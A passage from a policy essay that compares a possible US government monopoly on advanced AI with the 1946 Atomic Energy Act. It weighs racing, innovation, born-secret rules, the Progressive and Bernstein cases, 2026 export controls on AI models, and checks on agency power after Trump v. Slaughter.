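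An American AI monopoly would start with a smaller lead than the atomic monopoly had. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American models. Congress could forbid American companies to train frontier models, but the companies could download Chinese models instead unless Congress also banned possessing them. That ban would not apply to foreign users.

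A monopoly might widen the gap somewhat by ending public access to American models. Lau and colleagues mention that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of illicitly extracting capabilities from Claude. Outsiders couldn't do that to a model that never leaves a government network. Restricting chips would also slow Chinese developers, but the United States already restricts chip exports without owning the companies that design the chips, so chip restrictions are a weak reason for government ownership.

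One argument for a monopoly is that it would reduce the pressure to race. Several American companies now compete with each other as well as with China, and a single project could stop to test a dangerous model without losing customers to a domestic competitor. Bostrom agrees but adds that a leader has less room for such caution when rivals are close behind. Chinese models are only months behind, so the pause could be short.

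Foreign governments might also react badly. Bostrom argues that rivals would have a stronger incentive to run their own programs if the United States had a national project than if AI were developed by companies in which they could buy shares. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that if Washington treats frontier AI only as something to deny Beijing, Beijing will see every tie between an American lab and the U.S. government as part of an effort to contain China. History gives this some support. The Soviet program began before the Act, so the American monopoly didn't cause it, but the monopoly didn't stop it. Five months after the Soviet test, Truman announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb. A monopoly on AGI would probably reduce racing among American companies but intensify it between countries.

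### Innovation under the AEC

The AEC was good at what the government most wanted. The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs in 1947 to more than 1,100 in 1953, and the AEC tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. In December 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho produced the first usable electricity from nuclear power, initially lighting four bulbs. The AEC and the Navy then developed the reactor for the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. The AEC also created some competition within its monopoly by opening a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly to push Los Alamos.

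Civilian power developed more slowly. By 1954 utilities and manufacturers wanted to enter the field, Britain was building a power station, and Congress hoped that private money would speed up development. Secrecy had also lost some of its purpose. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which The National Interest links to that speech, let private companies own reactors under AEC licenses and eased the rules on patents and on cooperation with allies.

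The government still owned the fuel after 1954. For another ten years, a utility could own a reactor but had to lease the fissionable material inside it. Congress allowed private ownership of the material in 1964, with a transition that ran into the early 1970s. Companies were also slow to enter the industry after 1954. Many feared ruinous lawsuits after an accident, and in 1957 Congress capped their liability. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, later that year, had a government-owned reactor.

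Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that government ownership of AI would stop this sort of progress. He writes that markets reveal which ideas work because many firms try and fail, and that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. Under government ownership, he says, officials would choose the winners and companies would spend their effort pleasing them. His examples include the federal government's special stake in U.S. Steel, which the Trump administration used to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. The board protected existing airlines so thoroughly that the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter had appointed to deal with it, decided to help abolish it.

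The examples are good evidence that officials protect incumbents. But the airlines were regulated private companies, so the Civil Aeronautics Board is evidence against strict licensing at least as much as against state ownership. Thierer does not discuss the AEC, but James Erwin criticizes it in The Hill for putting bombs ahead of electricity, according to a summary by Americans for Tax Reform, where Erwin worked. That is a fair description of the AEC's priorities, though a government without a monopoly might have had the same priorities in the early Cold War.

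Defenders of public ownership reply that governments have often been good innovators. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* cites spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power, and proposes managing the companies' product development as the national laboratories are managed. The Vanderbilt paper quoted by Glenn K. Lockwood makes a similar argument, drawing on the work of the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Lockwood is unconvinced and asks for a fuller argument that government involvement would speed up the AI industry. The objection is reasonable, because the government can fund a breakthrough without forbidding others to attempt one.

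The AEC's record shows that a state monopoly with a large budget and a clear military goal can do difficult research quickly. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the law kept private firms out after 1946 and we can't know how fast they would have developed nuclear power. The AEC also took over a field with almost no private industry, whereas an AI monopoly would have to shut down existing competition. Thierer's argument therefore has more force for AI than it would have had for nuclear power in 1946.

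### Control without ownership

Some analysts expect the government to get the security it wants through "soft nationalization", gradually increasing its control over companies that remain private. It could place inspectors inside a lab, require advance approval for large training runs, vet customers or demand a board seat, and adopt stronger measures as the danger grew. Bostrom points to defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin. The government usually owns no part of them, but it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, controls what they share with foreigners and stations its own staff in their plants.

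In June 2026 the government restricted access to frontier AI without buying anything. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials were worried about a reported way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily. The company could not block only foreigners in real time, so it shut off public access everywhere.

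The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department had often used private letters of this kind to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. On 26 June the department restored access to Mythos for roughly 100 approved American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls completely. Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the White House's request.

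Supporters of a monopoly can point out that the controls stopped people from using the models but left Anthropic with the weights, and that nothing in the letter prevented it from training a successor. The process was also poor. Officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Congress could fix that by writing rules for licensing and emergency shutdowns, without spending trillions of dollars on shares.

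Unlike the state monopoly of the 1946 Act, Bostrom's open global investment model would let investors worldwide own shares in AGI companies, and it would make it harder for the American government to seize them. In one version, a single foreign country could hold up to about 20 percent of a company. The American government would still regulate the companies and could halt unsafe development, but it would promise not to nationalize them. Bostrom also suggests placing some data centers abroad, or giving a group of countries the joint power to switch off the American ones if the government broke that promise.

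Bostrom objects partly on grounds of fairness, since an American national project would leave out the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, Bostrom scores such a project at about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. World stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, and it depends on counting the whole world. Among Americans, votes are spread far more evenly than shares, so a supporter of public ownership who cares mainly about American citizens could conclude that a national project is fairer.

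Open global investment can also be combined with a monopoly. In one variant, the United States would license a single AGI company and make rival projects illegal, as the 1946 Act did for plutonium plants, but private shareholders would own the company. This would keep the advantage of having one developer able to slow down. Storing copies of the weights in foreign data centers would protect investors from the US government, but it would also create more places to steal the weights from, a security problem the AEC never had.

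## Secrecy, free speech and concentrated power

### How the secrecy rule affected scientists

"Born secret" is an interpretation of the 1946 Act, which does not contain the phrase. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Arvin Quist (2002) explains that this interpretation comes from how Congress defined restricted data. The definition covered information by subject, and the AEC could only remove information from the category, so new discoveries in those subjects were secret by default.

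McMahon's first draft would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only the related technical information. A witness told the Senate committee that the two categories overlapped "in indescribable confusion", and Congress dropped the distinction. Physicists were then unsure what they could safely publish. Someone without a clearance could lawfully work out a restricted fact but have no right to tell a colleague about it or even keep the notes.

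The rule rarely affected outsiders at first, because most of the research it covered took place in AEC facilities. When it did, they usually complied. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies stopped their research on enriching uranium with centrifuges at the AEC's request. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information, and whose work the government classified.

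The Energy Department later softened the rule. Since 1998, privately produced information has counted as restricted data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally decides in writing that it is. The Secretary first made such a decision in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

Some of the best evidence that scientific secrecy can work comes from before the Act, when it was voluntary. In 1940 American physicists held back a paper reporting that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Leo Szilard, who had led the campaign for silence, told senators in 1945 that secrecy within the American project had also caused delays. He said American researchers failed to see in 1940 that they could separate enough uranium 235 for a bomb because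 they couldn't compare notes, whereas British scientists, who were free to share their findings with each other, worked it out by mid-1941.

### The *Progressive* case

Congress kept the born-secret rule almost unchanged in the 1954 Act. According to Mark and Scher, only one court has directly examined the rule, in 1979.

*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, had commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he visited weapons facilities and interviewed government employees with the Energy Department's permission, usually telling them what he was working on. He pieced together the basic design of a hydrogen bomb without a security clearance or access to classified weapons documents,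 though someone may have leaked him an idea or two.

In March 1979 the editors sent a final draft for comment to the Energy Department, which went to court to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order the next day, saying he would think long and hard "before I gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", the dictator of Uganda. Later that month he granted a preliminary injunction.

The government argued that the article was restricted data even though it was Morland's own work, and that the Act expressly allowed injunctions. It said that even if the separate facts were public, the article was dangerous because it presented "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The magazine replied that everything in the article came from public sources. Theodore Postol, who worked at one of the department's laboratories, swore that any competent physicist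 could derive the same information from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors.

Warren had to decide how dangerous an article must be before a judge may stop it. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 the government claimed only that Morland's article would raise the risk of other countries getting hydrogen bombs sooner, not that it would cause immediate harm. Warren stretched the word "immediate" a long way when he found that the article met the test anyway, because wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

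The secrecy rules also made it hard for the magazine to defend itself. Its lawyers obtained clearances but could not tell Morland or the editors what they learned in closed hearings. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the Los Alamos library, but Warren ruled that the government had declassified them by mistake and that this did not put them in the public domain. Many newspapers sided with the government, partly because they expected the magazine to lose, which would weaken press freedom.

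In September 1979 the *Madison Press Connection* published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, explaining what he had deduced from public sources. The government dropped its case as moot before the appeals court ruled, after the injunction had lasted six months, and Morland's article appeared in November. The born-secret rule is still law, and no higher court has decided whether it is constitutional.

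### Papers, code and weights

An AI version of the rule would immediately affect private researchers, since companies and universities do much of the work. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but probably not model weights. People write algorithms, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. A set of weights can contain trillions of numbers that nobody reads, and it works as instructions to a machine.

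The main free speech precedent is a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. The government's arms export rules treated encryption software like a weapon and required a license for it. Bernstein said this kept him from teaching the method, presenting it at conferences or discussing it online. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was a form of speech. An appeals court later declined to extend that protection to object code, the version that a machine runs. The case ended before it reached the Supreme Court, so it isn't binding precedent.

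Bernstein's case is a problem for anyone who wants to classify AI research. Like AI, encryption had military uses, and the government wanted to keep it from foreign adversaries. A new way of training models closely resembles Snuffle, because a researcher can explain it in a paper or a few pages of code. A file of weights looks more like object code, though the comparison is imperfect because a language model's function is to produce language, and a developer might publish its weights so that other scientists can study them. Courts have often upheld restrictions on what software does, including software for making untraceable guns, without settling whether the software is speech.

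A ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before publication, and courts would presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher think it would need hard evidence to do so, and in 2025 they saw no demonstration of AI's destructive power like the one the government had for the bomb. Warren's ruling would help the government because he held that a risk of future harm was enough. But his case concerned the design of a proven weapon, whereas a paper on training methods might only help someone build a dangerous model later.

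Requiring approval before a company releases a model would be easier to defend. Courts can accept licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions come promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify each refusal. In 2010 the Supreme Court also let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in law, without proof that the groups were about to attack. The 1946 Act's secrecy rules would be harder to copy than its ownership rules, because Congress could probably take the weights if it paid for them but would struggle to stop people from sharing how to make them.

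### Other uses of the atomic precedent

Aaron Scher, one of those two authors, also helped write a draft treaty to restrict AI research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the 1946 Act as a precedent for restricting dangerous information in advance. The treaty would restrict research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways of training it across scattered sites, and more efficient chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind.

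The treaty would go further than the Act's secrecy rule by banning the research itself. Quist notes that the law never forbade people to generate restricted data, only to share it with anyone unauthorized. To check compliance with the treaty, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Their treaty would restrict ownership less than the Act did, since large data centers could stay in private hands under inspection.

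The boundary would be as hard to draw as the one Congress gave up on in 1946, because a cheaper way to train a medical model may also be a cheaper way to train a general one. *Article VIII*, a version of the same provision on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. It would restrict any improvement to the methods of building frontier models that made them more capable or efficient, as well as research on kinds of AI other than machine learning. Its scope would be clearer, but it would cover far more ordinary science. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the constitutional question about born secrets is unresolved. A treaty wouldn't resolve it, because the First Amendment limits treaties too.

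Atomic law may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb could be communicating restricted data, even if it had assembled the instructions from public sources, as Morland did. If the model were closed, perhaps only its answers would be restricted, and the company could filter them. The weights of an open model might themselves be born secret, and nobody could recall the copies. A prosecutor could even use AI companies' published warnings about nuclear risks to show that the companies had reason to expect harm.

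Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability. That seems too confident, because their main authority is one preliminary injunction. They also question whether restricting information is the right approach, given how much Phillips and Morland worked out from public sources.

Some officials may have considered a much broader use of the precedent. In July 2024 the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz said they had told Biden administration officials that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. By their account, the officials replied, "we classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era" (Fortune, 2024), and added that the research had vanished and that the government could do the same again. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024. On their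 podcast, quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, the investors said they had met people including Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, but that doesn't establish who made the remark.

Andreessen told Joe Rogan that officials also planned to allow only two or three AI companies, which they would control, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. Sam Altman of OpenAI disputed his description of the meetings, according to the TechCrunch headline *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Andreessen invests in start-ups and cited the meetings as a reason for endorsing Trump, so he had a motive to make the officials sound extreme.

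Whoever made the remark exaggerated the history, since the 1946 Act left much of physics open. A few subjects did disappear from public view, including a weapons technique that also mattered for civilian fusion research. The officials would have needed a new law to do the same to AI.

### Government power and company power

The AEC's bombs and reactors were of little use for governing Americans. A government needs thousands of employees to read people's letters, decide who gets a benefit or arrest protesters, and some of them may refuse or talk to a newspaper. A state with the only AGI could use it to monitor communications, direct the police and run government offices, with far fewer people who might object. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the ways AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree. They accept that their own treaty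 creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the current course creates more.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance. The refusal mattered because a private company controlled the weights. Under a state monopoly, a contractor could still decline the work, but the government could give the same model to another contractor, as the AEC did with a uranium plant at Oak Ridge.

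Under private ownership, if one company reached AGI well before the others, its executives could gain power over jobs, news and elections that no voter had given them, and the government might come to depend on the company. But a company has no army or courts, and its customers can leave as long as it has competitors. A government can also regulate a company or break it up. Power is less concentrated with several companies at the frontier than it would be under a state monopoly, but the difference is smaller if there is only one.

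The arrangement Andreessen described would be dangerous in two ways, because the government would control the companies and also protect them from new rivals. He and Horowitz warned of "an OPEC of AI". Techdirt finds their defense of small companies unconvincing because Andreessen had been on Meta's board for years.

The best argument for government control of AI is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. That argument depends on the government keeping its AI out of election campaigns, and a president seeking reelection would have a strong reason to use it. A state monopoly would also give the most capable AI to a government that can arrest people, so the monopoly would need stronger checks than the Atomic Energy Commission had.

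### The Act's checks after *Trump v. Slaughter*

*Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on removal protection, leaves very little of the job security that the AEC's commissioners had. The case began when President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025. She was told that her continued service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court upheld the firing 6 to 3.

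The Court counts making rules for private parties, judging cases and suing on the government's behalf as executive power, and a commission enforcing a monopoly would probably do all three. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, based on its "distinct historical tradition". Congress couldn't use that exception by putting AI under the Federal Reserve, because the Court also barred giving the Federal Reserve powers "attenuated from monetary policy" (Jones Day, 2026).

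For the commission to act, Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority that included someone from the minority party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A president could still fire the minority members, but the commission might then be unable to act until the Senate confirmed replacements. These rules would slow an agency that has to keep up with AI, and they might not stop a president from misusing a model the government already had.

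A president can also weaken an agency without firing anyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work, lost much of its independence through executive orders in 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*. The president put the commission's rulemaking under the White House budget office and later ordered faster licensing.

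Congress could still create a strong oversight committee like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which it abolished in 1977. But oversight depends on what the agency reveals. The AEC considered its early work on the hydrogen bomb too secret to share with its own Military Liaison Committee, although the Act required it to keep that committee informed. Courts could review an AI commission's decisions, but people challenging them might be unable to see the evidence, as Morland was.

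Officials can also use rules about access to secrets against critics inside the program. In 1949 the AEC's General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against building the hydrogen bomb, partly because it would divert reactor capacity from making plutonium. Truman approved the bomb anyway. In 1954, after a hearing that covered Oppenheimer's past Communist associations and his advice on the bomb, the AEC voted 4 to 1 to deny him a clearance. The associations were real, and he had lied to security officers, but the AEC had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947. The Energy Department vacated the decision in 2022, citing a flawed process.

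Oppenheimer lost his influence on nuclear policy but kept his job running a research institute in Princeton, where he could still work on physics. Under a state monopoly on AGI, a researcher who lost their security clearance could not work on frontier AI anywhere in the country.
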